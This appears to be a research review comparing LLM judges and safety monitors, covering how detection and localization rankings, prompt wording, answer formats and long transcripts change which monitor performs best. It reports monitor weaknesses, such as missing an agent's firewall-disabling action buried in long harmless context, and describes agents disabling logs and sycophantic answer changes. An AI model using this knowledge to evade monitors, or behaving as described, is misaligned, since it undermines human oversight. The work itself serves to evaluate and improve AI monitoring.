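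The ranking also depends on how precisely a judge must locate the error. When the judges reported an error, DeepSeek came within one step of its actual location 76.1% of the time and o4-mini 75.9%. Across all 450 solutions, o4-mini leads DeepSeek by 12 points at naming the exact step but by only about 4 at coming within one step, because DeepSeek often named a step next to the correct one.

C2-Faith is therefore good evidence that locating an error is harder than detecting one, but poor evidence that the best judge differs between the two tasks. All three judges date from 2025, so their ranking is of little use for choosing a monitor now.

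### Tests on agents' transcripts

In *HINTBench*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on both tasks with complete transcripts, which removes the difference in context. Their main test has 400 synthetic transcripts in which an agent does something risky without an attacker's involvement, and 136 safe ones. The transcripts average 24 steps.

The detection score is the average of two F1 scores, one for risky transcripts and one for safe ones. F1 is twice the number of correct flags, divided by that doubled number plus the false alarms and the misses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first at both detection (80.3 out of 100) and localization (59.4), but Kimi-K2.5 fell from second at detection to sixth at localization, and GPT-5.5 rose from ninth to fourth. Spearman's rho between the two rankings is 0.74 for all 13 models but only 0.47 for the ten strongest.

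Much of this movement in rank is probably noise, because the models ranked second to seventh at localization were within 1.6 points of each other. Which model ranks first at detection also depends on the measure. The published scores imply that Kimi flagged 332 of the 400 risky transcripts and 21 of the 136 safe ones, while Sonnet flagged 350 and 33. Kimi's net discrimination is therefore 0.68 and Sonnet's is 0.63, so by that measure a different model ranks first on each task. But the gap is less than one standard error, largely because there are so few safe transcripts.

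Three trained people scored 91 at detection and 90 at localization on the same benchmark, so locating an error need not be much harder than detecting it for a reader who understands the transcript and knows the rule. The scoring was also lenient for the models, since an answer within three steps of the labelled one counted as correct. In a 24-step transcript with one error near the middle, a random guess would be counted correct 29% of the time.

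More reasoning may improve a model's performance on one task and harm it on the other. When Wang and colleagues raised GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from low to high, its detection score fell from 73.0 to 68.8 and its localization score rose from 56.5 to 58.4. Claude Opus 4.6 showed a similar pattern. A laboratory that tunes this setting on one task could choose the wrong value for the other, although the localization gains are small enough to be due to chance.

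Zhang and colleagues tested how well judges can identify which agent caused a failure, and at which step, when a group of agents works together. Every log comes from a failed task, so the test measures these two degrees of localization but not classification. They compared three methods, mostly with GPT-4o as the judge. The first gave the judge the whole log at once. The second showed the judge the log one step at a time and stopped at the first step it called a mistake. The third repeatedly asked the judge which half of the remaining log contained the mistake.

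The best method depended on whether the goal was to find the responsible agent or the exact step where the error occurred. On logs from automatically designed groups of agents, with the correct answer to the original task available, reading the whole log identified the responsible agent 54% of the time, compared with 35% for reading step by step. Reading step by step was better at finding the exact step, at 25.5% compared with 12.5%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that identifying the agent requires seeing how all the agents behaved, while the exact step is easy to miss in a long log.

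The reversal is weaker elsewhere in the data. Without the correct answer, reading step by step found the exact step 15.3% of the time, barely more than the 13.5% for reading the whole log, and the halving method beat both with 16.6%. On longer logs from a hand-built system, step-by-step reading scored 8.8% and whole-log reading 3.5%, but that is about five logs versus two. Reading the whole log was much better for naming the agent in all four comparisons.

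Results from Zhang and colleagues also suggest that the better model may depend on whether the task is to name the agent at fault or find the exact step, but the sample is too small to establish this. When given the whole log from the hand-built system, DeepSeek R1 named the right agent 57% of the time, against 41% for OpenAI's o1. But o1 found the exact step more often, 10.3% of the time against 3.4%, or in about six logs against two. When the models read the logs step by step, o1 did better on both tasks. The two models' prompts also differed slightly, because OpenAI's usage rules blocked the original prompt for o1.

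The tendency to name a step too early does not hold for every kind of transcript. *TrajAudit* (2026), which diagnoses failures of coding agents, often names a step that is too late. It located 54% to 57% of errors in the middle of a transcript but only 19% to 26% of those in the first fifth. A bad plan at the start may have no visible effect until much later, and there is little correct work before it to compare it with. The mathematical solutions in C2-Faith contained no errors in their first 30%, so that benchmark could not have revealed this weakness.

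### The right passage and the wrong verdict

According to Mittal and Arike, work on BIG-Bench Mistake, a 2023 dataset of flawed reasoning, showed that models struggled to find a faulty step but could correct it once they knew where it was. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) made the task easier by using only solutions that contained an error and, in one condition, also supplying a correct solution. On PRM800K, six models located the first error between 20% and 43% of the time without the correct solution, and between 24% and 50% of the time with it. Random guessing scored 9.5%. Whether a model could solve a problem was only weakly related to whether it found the error.

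Models can also fail in the opposite way, by pointing to the right place but giving the wrong verdict. Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, gave 15 models pairs of medical notes that differed in a single sentence. One note contained an error, such as the wrong bacterium, and the other was correct. The models read each note separately, quoted their evidence and decided whether the note contained an error.

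Thirteen of the 15 models judged both notes in a pair correctly less than 25% of the time, the rate expected from random guessing. The most common failure was to flag both the flawed note and the correct one. Zhang and Beheshti examined the evidence the models quoted in these failed pairs on the main English test set. Averaged over the models, the evidence from the flawed note overlapped with the erroneous sentence in 70% of the pairs, compared with 12.6% for a sentence chosen at random. In 38% of the failed pairs, the models also quoted the corresponding sentence from the correct note as an error.

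A model can quote the altered sentence without recognizing the mistake. That sentence usually states something important, such as a diagnosis, so a model that flags everything would naturally quote it. A localization test that contains only flawed notes would give the model credit for this habit. Correct versions of the notes reveal the habit because the model flags them too, so any localization test for monitors also needs error-free examples.

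A poorly chosen metric can favour models that struggle to tell flawed notes from correct ones. The three models with the highest F1 on the main English test set were also the three worst at judging both notes in a pair correctly. One of them, Gemma 3-4B, flagged 94% of the flawed notes and 93% of the correct ones across the four test sets, a net discrimination of about 0.01.

Judges can also locate errors nearly perfectly when the task is simple enough. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers a question using passages from a search. For each of 300 questions, they changed one fact in the passages, such as a 48% rise in attendance that became 35%, and had GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash write answers from the altered text. The same three models then checked every answer against the original passages. When a judge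 flagged an error, it cited one of the passages that the researchers had altered in 94.0% to 98.5% of cases, depending on the judge and on which model had written the answer.

Chance explains little of this, because the source dataset has about 15 passages per question and the researchers typically altered two. But the judge only had to find a passage that contradicted the answer, not the first error in a chain of reasoning. The percentages also exclude errors the judge failed to flag.

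Gemini detected the most errors in this study, while Grok cited an altered passage most reliably. The two judges' citation scores come from different sets of flagged answers, so this may not be another reversal between detection and localization. Grok missed more errors than Gemini did, and the ones it caught may have been easier to trace. A fair comparison would use only the answers that both judges flagged, or count every missed error as a failure to locate it.

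### What each use of a monitor requires

A monitor that raises alarms needs to classify well at a false-alarm rate the laboratory can tolerate. In *OpenClawBench*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5.4 with a much smaller model they had trained to spot faulty conduct in agents' transcripts. Both caught 81% of the transcripts labelled faulty, but GPT-5.4 flagged 42% of all transcripts and the smaller model 18%, which implies false-alarm rates of about 35% and 7%. Another model had produced most of the labels, though they matched human labels on 93% of a sample. The smaller model is clearly the better alarm here, regardless of which model locates errors better.

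Triage, the sorting of alarms for human review, also requires classification, but an approximate location can save the reviewer a lot of reading. The best choice then depends on how much the reviewer is willing to read. On the long logs in Zhang and colleagues' study, step-by-step reading came within one step of the error most often (14.7%), while reading the whole log came within five steps most often (43.1%). *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with errors inserted into scientific papers. Gemini 2.5 Pro found more of the errors than Claude Sonnet 4.5 when each could name three passages, but fewer when each could name ten. Both gaps were small, and GPT 5 came first in both cases.

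Rollback means returning an agent to its state before an error and letting it try again. Liu and colleagues designed TrajAD for this purpose. It checks the transcript at regular intervals, identifies the first bad step and restarts the agent from the step before. If the monitor picks a step that is too early, the agent repeats some good work, but if it picks one that is too late, the error stays in place and the agent builds on it again. For rollback, the early answers common in C2-Faith therefore do less harm than TrajAudit's late ones, and a test that scores only the distance from the right step would hide this difference. Rollback cannot recall an email or undo a payment, so the monitor has to flag such actions before the agent takes them.

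Providing a training signal is the most demanding use of a judge, because a developer may reward or penalize a model for every step the judge assesses. If the judge names the wrong step, the developer penalizes good work and leaves the error unpenalized. False alarms on error-free solutions matter just as much. A developer who used the C2-Faith judges this way on whole solutions would have penalized a step in at least 40% of the solutions that contained no error.

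## Prompt wording and answer format

C2-Faith used a single prompt for each task, so some of its results may depend on those prompts. A developer can reword a judge's question, phrase it negatively instead of positively, change the answer format, or ask for reasons and quoted evidence. Some of these changes make nearly all judges stricter or more lenient, which doesn't necessarily change their ranking, while others help one judge and harm another.

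### Rewording the question

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested how often 25 judges changed their verdicts when only the wording of the instruction changed. For example, one version asked whether a statement was factually correct, and another asked whether it was accurate. The judges also rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, chose the passage that better answered a query, and chose the better of two chatbot answers.

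Each judge also received the same wording twice, so that run-to-run noise would not count as an effect of the wording. The effect is the share of verdicts that stayed the same after rewording, minus the share that stayed the same when the wording was repeated. On average, rewording lowered agreement by 18.1 percentage points on coherence, 5.7 on factual accuracy, 4.5 on chatbot answers and 3.4 on passages. These averages exclude judges that gave inconsistent verdicts on more than 10% of repeats in a task. Models from the same company tend to behave alike, and once Bellibatlu and colleagues allowed for this, only the effects on coherence and factual accuracy were clearly larger than two points, the smallest effect they considered important.

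The measure understates the effect of wording on noisy judges. If a judge gives verdict k with probability p_k under one wording and q_k under the other, the expected change in agreement is

−½ Σ (p_k − q_k)².

If rewording lowers the chance that a judge answers yes from 90% to 60%, agreement falls by only 9 points. Agreement falls by 100 points for a judge that always answers yes to one wording and no to the other.

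Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the same problem when Bellibatlu and colleagues ran it through an agent harness, the software that lets a model work as an agent, instead of calling it directly. On coherence, its agreement with itself fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, and its agreement across wordings fell from 79.2% to 56.0%. The gap between the two, which measures the effect of rewording, therefore shrank from 20.6 points to 12.4, although the verdicts had become much less reliable.

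Rewording the prompt affects some judges more than others. On factual accuracy, it lowered Gemma 4 31B's score by 1.2 points and Magistral Small's by 14.0. Model size did not predict the drop among three Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

These figures limit how much rewording could change the ranking of judges by accuracy, but they don't show whether it changes which judge is most accurate, because a judge can be consistently wrong. Between two wordings, a judge's accuracy cannot change by more than the share of its verdicts that changed. On factual accuracy, that share was 2.4% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 19.6% for Magistral Small. Rewording can reverse the order of two judges only if the accuracy gap between them is smaller than their two shares combined. In practice, many changes cancel out because some verdicts become right while others become wrong.

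*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) ranked twelve judges under three prompts. The judges compared 2,205 pairs of chatbot responses in seven languages, choosing A, B or a tie for each pair on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. The paper scored their choices against human preferences using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three possible answers.

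The same judge came first under all three prompts in only 4 of the 35 combinations of language and criterion. Kendall's tau between the rankings from two prompts averaged 0.59, but fell to 0.47 without the three judges that most often gave unreadable answers. Those judges usually stayed near the bottom, which made the rankings look more stable than they were.

Changing the prompt affected the strongest judges' scores least. Averaged over languages and criteria, the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 varied by less than one point between prompts, compared with 8.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B. Gemini also had the highest average score in the main results, 49.4 to GPT-5's 46.8. It would probably have been the best choice of a single judge for all languages and criteria under any of the prompts, but for judging naturalness in a single language, at least one prompt would have produced a different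 winner.

Some of this reordering is probably noise, since each judge answered each prompt only once and the Spanish part of the test has just 86 pairs. But small samples cannot explain all of it, because English has by far the most pairs (1,242) and the lowest average tau (0.47).

Besides their wording, the three prompts differed in the role they gave the judge, such as expert evaluator or impartial judge, and in the layout they requested for verdicts. *PRIMEAPE* is therefore good evidence that changing the whole prompt can reorder judges, but weaker evidence that paraphrasing alone can.

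### Turning the question around

An earlier version of *JudgeSense* included a negative question among its paraphrases. It asked whether a response contained factual errors, so "no" meant that the response was accurate. The scoring compared only the words "yes" and "no", so it recorded judges that answered both versions correctly as contradicting themselves. Every judge appeared to change its verdicts at nearly the same rate, which suggested a fault in the test. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew that version and built a new one without negative questions, so this error did not contribute to the 5.7-point effect on factual accuracy.

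If the scoring is correct, reversing the question is a useful test of a judge's consistency. In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 14 judges both whether a text was toxic and whether it was non-toxic. A consistent judge answers yes to one question and no to the other. They also used reversed questions to test whether judges were consistent about whether an answer was true, whether a sentence was grammatical and whether a response gave real help with a prohibited goal.

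Every judge gave contradictory answers on some cases. The average contradiction rate was 5.7% for GPT-5-mini, 5.8% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 3.2 1B, which is worse than the 50% expected from random answers. These rates include run-to-run noise, because the measure does not subtract how often a judge's answers differ when the same prompt is repeated.

A larger model was sometimes less consistent than a smaller one. Qwen 2.5 14B contradicted itself on 70.9% of the toxicity cases, while the 7B version did so on 5.7%. One of two contradictory verdicts must be wrong, so the 14B model's accuracy over both questions was at most about 65%. It contradicted itself on only 4.3% of the grammar cases, so testing it on grammar alone would not have revealed the problem on toxicity.

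Hwang and colleagues also found that Llama models leaned slightly towards answering yes and OpenAI's models slightly towards no. In monitoring, such leanings can reverse an apparent ranking. Suppose monitor X leans towards yes and monitor Y towards no. When asked whether a transcript contains misbehaviour, X flags 85% of bad transcripts and 15% of good ones, while Y flags 75% and 5%. If they are instead asked whether the transcript is free of misbehaviour, a yes means no alarm, so X might flag 75% and 5%, and Y 85% and 15%. Y now has the higher detection rate, but both monitors have a net discrimination of 0.70 under both questions.

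This example implies leanings of five percentage points in each direction. Thirteen of the 14 judges leaned less than that, and the Llama and OpenAI models all leaned by less than 2.5 points. The study therefore shows that a negative question shifts judges in different directions, but not that it changes which judge is most accurate.

### Changing the form of the answer

A judge's score can fall sharply because software cannot read its answers. On the English part of *PRIMEAPE*, Phi-4-mini ranked second of twelve with a prompt that asked for numbered verdicts, and 99% of its verdicts were readable. With a prompt that asked for a bulleted list, only 52% were readable and it ranked eleventh. With a third prompt, nearly all its verdicts were readable but it ranked only ninth, so unreadable answers explain only part of the change in rank.

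Judges may also refuse to answer. In *JudgeSense*, one Claude Sonnet model declined about a quarter of the requests to compare medical passages, while many other judges declined none. A laboratory that treats a monitor's refusal as "no alarm" could miss misbehaviour in the very transcripts that contain dangerous material.

Even when every answer is readable, a longer scale gives a judge more ratings to switch between. When Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped the coherence ratings into high (4 and 5) and low (the rest), the loss from rewording the prompt fell from 18.1 points to 7.4, only slightly more than the loss for factual accuracy. Most of the apparent instability on coherence therefore came from the five-point scale.

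That is not a strong reason to prefer yes-or-no answers, because they can hide a change in the judge's confidence. If rewording the prompt lowers a judge's confidence that an agent misbehaved from 95% to 55%, the answer may still be yes. A score would show that the transcript is close to the threshold. Suspicion scores also did better than yes-or-no answers in the tests by Storf and colleagues.

The choice of scale can also shift most judges' scores in the same direction. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared ten reasoning models' ratings of the sentiment and toxicity of sentences with people's ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. When the judges used a scale from −3 to 3, their toxicity ratings were on average 0.31 points too high after conversion to the human scale. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that the judges read zero as "neutral"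 rather than as the middle of the range. Longer instructions that explained the scale reduced the error.

The order of the judges changed as well. Four scales and three levels of prompt detail gave twelve designs for each task. Five models ranked first under at least one sentiment design, and six ranked first under at least one toxicity design. GLM-5.3 was first in four toxicity designs and ninth in two others. Claude Haiku 4.5 was in the top three for sentiment on seven-point scales but between eighth and tenth on a scale from 0 to 100.

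Much of this reordering has little practical effect. On sentiment, a judge's average rating typically differed from the human average by 0.07 points on the seven-point scale, so the judges were close enough for a small change to reorder them. A laboratory that chose the wrong judge would have low selection regret. The problem is more serious for toxicity, where changing the scale alone could move a judge's average by up to 0.93 points.

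### A possible cause inside the model

In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) looked inside five open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters for the source of format effects. In one example, Gemma-3-12B gave two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake a similarity rating of 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

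They propose that a model first forms an evaluation that does not depend on the answer format, using a shared part they call the latent evaluator. Later parts, which they call task formatters, then convert that evaluation into the word or number the prompt requires. If so, changing the format can alter the verdict without changing the evaluation.

To find the two parts, Feldhus and colleagues ran each model on pairs of prompts whose correct ratings differed. They measured the model's expected rating, Σ r·P(r), where P(r) is the probability the model gives to rating r. For each connection from one component to another, they multiplied the difference in the first component's activations between the two prompts by the sensitivity of the expected rating to the second component. The product estimates how much the connection contributes to the difference in ratings.

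They then checked the estimates by running the model on one prompt while setting the most important connections to their values from the other prompt. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, setting at most 200 connections this way recovered nearly all of the difference in expected rating.

Next they traced the same judgements with yes-or-no or other category labels in place of ratings. The connections that appeared in both formats made up the latent evaluator. When they switched off its components, judgement collapsed on the rating tasks they tested. In four of the five models, this usually lowered scores on tests of factual knowledge less than switching off the same number of random components did. The exception was Gemma-3-12B, whose score on a test of clinical knowledge fell from 79% to 18%, compared with an average of about 56% when random components were switched off. This model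 therefore seems to use its evaluator components for other tasks too.

The most direct test of the theory transferred activations between formats. Feldhus and colleagues recorded the latent evaluator's activations while the model gave a top rating, then inserted them while it answered a category question that would normally get a negative answer. If the two formats share an evaluation, the answer should become positive. The table shows how often it did, in percent. An asterisk marks results from 26 or fewer pairs.

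| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-14B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 100.0* | 25.0* | 14.9 | 91.7* | 0.0 |
| Logical inference | 99.1 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| Sentence similarity | 100.0 | – | 50.0 | 5.1 | 96.8 |
| Sentiment | 66.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 31.2 | 1.1 |
| Response quality | 100.0 | 22.2* | 7.7* | 41.2 | 5.3* |

The results for Qwen2.5-7B fit the theory well, but for the other four models, the transfer changed more than half of the answers in only 2 of 19 combinations. Feldhus and colleagues attribute many failures to the formatter. Logical inference, for example, has three competing labels, and the inserted signal may spread across them without making any one the most likely. Competition among three labels cannot explain why the transfer also failed on two-label tasks, such as grammar in Gemma-3-27B.

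They acknowledge that the inserted pattern may instead be tied to the rating format. They favour the formatter as the explanation because adjusting the activations along a single direction still shifted the output when inserting the whole pattern did not. The shared evaluator is therefore a plausible cause of format effects, but the direct evidence that one format's evaluation can be used in another comes mainly from one small model.

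If the theory is right, two judges with equally good internal evaluations could swap ranks when the format changes, because one converts its evaluation into answers less reliably. Feldhus and colleagues studied how each model produces its answers, not which model judges best, so they did not test this.

### Asking for reasons or quoted evidence

On *PRIMEAPE*, the effect of asking a judge for reasons depended on how many criteria it assessed at once. Asking for a short reason for each criterion raised macro-F1 by 1.4 points on average when the judge assessed all five in one answer, but asking for a reason lowered it by 1.5 points when the judge assessed each criterion separately.

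Most of the improvement from asking for reasons came from weak judges giving more readable verdicts. The three judges with the most unreadable answers gained 7.0 points on average, and their share of readable verdicts rose by 10.9 percentage points. Six of the other nine judges got worse. Asking for reasons therefore narrows the gap between judges that have trouble with the format and those that don't, but it doesn't reliably improve the stronger judges.

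A convincing reason was also poor evidence that the verdict was right. Mikhailov and colleagues showed people only the judges' reasons and asked which response each one favoured. When a judge's verdict was wrong, readers inferred that verdict from 87% of the reasons and the correct one from only 2%. A reviewer who reads a monitor's explanation but not the transcript would have trouble noticing such mistakes.

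For monitors, the best evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who compared a yes-or-no prompt with a quoted-evidence prompt on AutoMonitor-Bench. The benchmark pairs each bad response with a good response to the same task. Under the quoted-evidence prompt, the monitor also had to give the type and severity of the misbehaviour, and was told to be conservative.

Across the 22 models, the evidence prompt reduced misses on explicit violations, such as harmful instructions or insecure code, but sharply increased false alarms. Yang and colleagues suggest that asking for evidence leads a monitor to read too much into suspicious text that is easy to quote. In the disk-cleaning example, the command that deletes old files is as easy to quote as the one that switches off the log. In their medical-error study, Zhang and Beheshti similarly found that models quoted the key sentence of a note as an error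 even when it was correct.

The evidence prompt helped less with sycophancy and bias, where a hint in the task, such as a user's mistaken suggestion, had led a model to abandon a correct answer. The hint's influence may be spread through the reasoning, with no single sentence that proves it. The effect of the prompt varied between monitors. On these cases, GPT-4o-mini's miss rate fell from 29% to 11% while its false-alarm rate rose from 25% to 55%. DeepSeek-V3's miss rate rose from 33% to 37% while its false-alarm rate fell from 21% to 15%.

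Yang and colleagues report results for four monitors in enough detail to calculate net discrimination. The last row under each prompt is a rough estimate of the detection rate each monitor would have at a false-alarm rate of 36%, based on the binormal model with equal spread.

| | Gemini-2.5-Flash | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Yes-or-no prompt** | | | | |
| Miss rate | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
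| False-alarm rate | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Net discrimination | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Detection rate at 36% false alarms | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| **Evidence prompt** | | | | |
| Miss rate | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Net discrimination | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Detection rate at 36% false alarms | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

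Qwen3-14B rises from last to first by net discrimination. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the change. If we treat the results as independent, the gap between Qwen and Gemini is about eight standard errors under the yes-or-no prompt and about four in the other direction under the evidence prompt.

Most of the reversal at the top comes from the threshold. The evidence prompt made Gemini flag far more cases of every kind, including good ones, which lowered its net discrimination. At equal false-alarm rates, Gemini would still have detected about as much as Qwen. But the threshold does not explain all of Qwen's rise. Qwen's estimated detection rate rose by 13 points while the other three monitors' rates fell by 3 to 6, which moved Qwen from well behind DeepSeek to slightly ahead. This is a real interaction between monitor and prompt, but the request for quotations may not have caused it,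 because the evidence prompt also asked for caution and a severity rating.

Yang and colleagues also tried adding labelled examples to the yes-or-no prompt. This brought the four monitors' net discrimination scores closer together, to between 0.34 and 0.43. Gemini and DeepSeek tied for first, and Qwen scored slightly lower. A laboratory choosing among these monitors by net discrimination could have chosen Gemini, Qwen or DeepSeek, depending on the prompt.

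### How much the prompt matters

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua and colleagues argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from crude ways of scoring answers. As Bellibatlu and colleagues describe the argument, strict answer matching is one such method, and scores vary less between prompts when a language model grades the answers instead. Strict matching can mark a correct answer wrong because of its unexpected form.

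Phi-4-mini's fall from second to eleventh supports this argument, since software failed to read about half of its verdicts under the second prompt. But Hua and colleagues wrote about models that take tests, and their solution relies on a judge whose own verdicts may depend on the prompt. Unreadable answers also cannot explain the results for Llama 3 8B in *JudgeSense*. On coherence, all of its answers were readable and it gave the same rating each time a prompt was repeated, but it changed a third of its ratings when the wording changed.

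Vaugrante and Hagendorff provide stronger evidence that prompts often matter little. Their ten models also checked 600 answers to difficult exam questions, with the correct answer available. Combining each model with three levels of prompt detail and two levels of reasoning effort gave 60 designs. Accuracy averaged 96.5% and was never below 92.7%. Changing the level of prompt detail changed accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points on average, compared with 0.1 for reasoning effort and 1.2 for the model.

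Those accuracies are probably somewhat too high. When at least 90% of the designs agreed on a case, their verdict became the correct label, so an error that nearly all the judges made would count as correct. Judges shared errors on *PRIMEAPE*, where the five best all gave the same verdict against the human label in 8.9% of comparisons, and a majority vote among them did no better than Gemini alone. Shared errors are probably less common when the judge can see the correct answer, but they can't be detected from these labels.

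The average also hides large differences on difficult cases. All 60 designs agreed on 429 of the 600 answers, so only the other 171 could distinguish them. Changing the level of detail changed 2.5% of verdicts across all 600 answers, but 17.5% on the 47 most ambiguous answers. Changing the model changed 4.1% of verdicts overall and 36.5% on those 47.

More detailed prompts also changed the kind of error judges made. Accepting wrong answers accounted for 81.3% of their errors with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest. A judge with average accuracy makes about 21 errors in 600 cases. At those rates, it would accept about 17 wrong answers and reject 4 correct ones with the shortest prompt, and accept about 11 wrong answers and reject 10 correct ones with the longest. Its accuracy would be the same, but a laboratory that relies on it to catch wrong answers would miss about a third fewer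 with the longest prompt.

Nine of the ten models became stricter with more detail, but the models still differed greatly in strictness. On the 124 cases where at least 90% but not all of the designs agreed, GPT-5.5 erred only by rejecting correct answers, while Gemini 3.7 Flash erred only by accepting wrong ones.

These results are consistent if changing the prompt mainly changes verdicts on borderline cases. When most cases are clear, average accuracy hardly changes. The ranking can still change when judges have similar scores, because good judges agree on the clear cases and differ only on the borderline ones. In the exam test, changing the model affected accuracy three times as much as changing the level of detail, so large gaps between models would usually remain under a new prompt. On *PRIMEAPE*, the judges ranked second to fifth were within 2.5 points of each other on average, while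 a judge's score on one criterion in one language typically differed by 5.5 to 9.6 points between its best and worst prompts.

Monitoring is probably closer to *PRIMEAPE* than to the exam test, because a monitor has no answer key and often must decide whether an unusual action was justified. On AutoMonitor-Bench, the evidence prompt raised the false-alarm rates of three of the four monitors by 12 to 22 percentage points. If those monitors returned scores, a laboratory could undo much of that shift by raising the threshold, but with yes-or-no answers it would have to change the prompt again.

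## Transcript length and the evidence a monitor is given

A monitor receives a transcript along with its prompt. The transcript may be a few lines or several hundred pages long, and it may not contain the evidence needed to answer the question. C2-Faith changed the amount of text and the question at the same time, so it could not isolate the effect of length. Several other studies suggest that longer transcripts lower some monitors' scores much more than others', which can change how the monitors rank.

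### Misses in long transcripts

The transcripts of coding agents often exceed 500,000 tokens (the words or pieces of words that language models read), but monitoring benchmarks have rarely included any longer than 100,000. In *Classifier Context Rot*, Martin and Roger therefore started with shorter transcripts in which an agent takes a subtly dangerous action, disabling a firewall, and put 800,000 tokens of harmless coding work in front of them. Monitors based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 missed the action 2 to 30 times more often than in the original transcripts. The question and the action stayed the same, so the harmless text must have caused the extra misses.

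In another test, an obviously dangerous command was inserted into a harmless session. None of the three monitors caught every such command in the longer transcripts, and commands in the middle were the hardest to detect.

Monitors usually did better when they reasoned more before answering, and the difference could be large. With 500,000 tokens of harmless text before the firewall transcript and 100,000 after it, a monitor without extended reasoning detected only 5% of the dangerous actions, while the detection rate of Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning fell much less. However, GPT-5.4 gained nothing from a larger reasoning budget when all the harmless text came before the transcript.

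The decline also occurs outside monitoring. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) found that models did worse, though unevenly, as the input grew, even on deliberately simple tasks. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) reports that some individual answers flip when the input includes irrelevant text, and that aggregate accuracy hides these changes.

The range of 2 to 30 does not show which monitor is best on long transcripts. If one monitor's miss rate rose from 1% to 30% and another's from 20% to 40%, the first would still miss less despite its far larger increase. Martin and Roger warn that their comparisons between lengths are more reliable than their comparisons between models. Each monitor answered only yes or no. They adjusted each monitor's prompt until it flagged fewer than 2% of clean transcripts, but did not measure the rate more precisely.

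That imprecision could matter a lot. In the binormal model, a monitor with a = 2.5 and b = 1 detects 66% of bad transcripts at a false-alarm rate of 1.8% but only 35% at 0.2%. Two monitors with the same a and b could therefore have very different detection rates while both met the 2% limit. Part of the decline with length could have the same cause, if a monitor's threshold for raising an alarm rises after it reads a lot of harmless work.

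### Unequal losses

In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) tested whether monitors could tell when a response to one customer of a shared service contained another customer's data. In one version of the test, each monitor saw the session, a second run of the same request in which the other customer's data was different, and a rule to flag any change in the value the assistant gave. When Xu lengthened the sessions from 2 to 64 turns by adding unrelated work, two of the seven models, Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B, lost up to 39 points, while the other five stayed about level or gained up to 9.

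These are points of balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of good cases that the monitor passes. Balanced accuracy equals (1 + net discrimination)/2, so a loss of 39 points means net discrimination fell by 0.78. Both models went from nearly perfect on short sessions to barely better than chance on long ones, and their short-session scores did not predict the drop. With 80 leaks and 80 clean sessions, the usual number in this study, the standard error is at most about 4 points, so noise cannot explain the drop. The average over all seven models fell smoothly with length, but no single model's score did.

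All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, but small judges from late 2026 can fail in a similar way. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) compared 18 judges, including 14 decision models, which return a probability for each possible answer without writing text. The judges read a long context and chose the better of two responses. Kev-4B, a decision model with four billion parameters, was right 78.0% of the time at about 4,000 tokens and 59.3% at about 8,000. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 72.9% and 76.3%, so it ranked below Kev-4B at the shorter length and above it at the longer one.

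Each of those lengths had only 59 cases. Kev-4B led by three cases at 4,000 tokens, which could easily be chance. Haiku led by ten cases at 8,000, or about two standard errors if we treat the results as independent. It is safer to conclude that Kev-4B keeps up with larger judges on short inputs and falls behind on longer ones. Over all 216 cases that Kev-4B could read, Haiku led by 8.6 points (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 16.2).

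The best judge hardly changed, however. GPT-5.6 with reasoning came first or tied for first at every length up to 32,000 tokens, and the one group of longer transcripts had only nine cases. A laboratory that picked the winner at 4,000 tokens would have had no selection regret at any length up to 32,000. A laboratory that picked Kev-4B because it was cheap and seemed just as good would have lost about 25 points at 8,000 tokens.

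Two decision models, d1-ultra and Microsoft Decision-1, had some of the lowest scores because of their input limit rather than their judgement. They accept at most 32,000 tokens, so the service rejected most of the longer inputs, and Subramanian counted the rejections as errors. On the inputs they could process, the models scored 73.8% and 70.4%.

Subramanian's cases came from Long-RewardBench, a benchmark that Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) introduced in *LongRM*. Their own results show much larger changes in rank. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each of four judges chose the better response, by length in tokens.

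| | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.9 | 59.7 | 44.5 | 32.8 | 45.7 | 36.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.4 | 57.1 | 59.6 | 64.2 | 69.8 | 80.8 |
| Skywork-Critic-8B | 59.5 | 58.1 | 60.5 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 42.6 |
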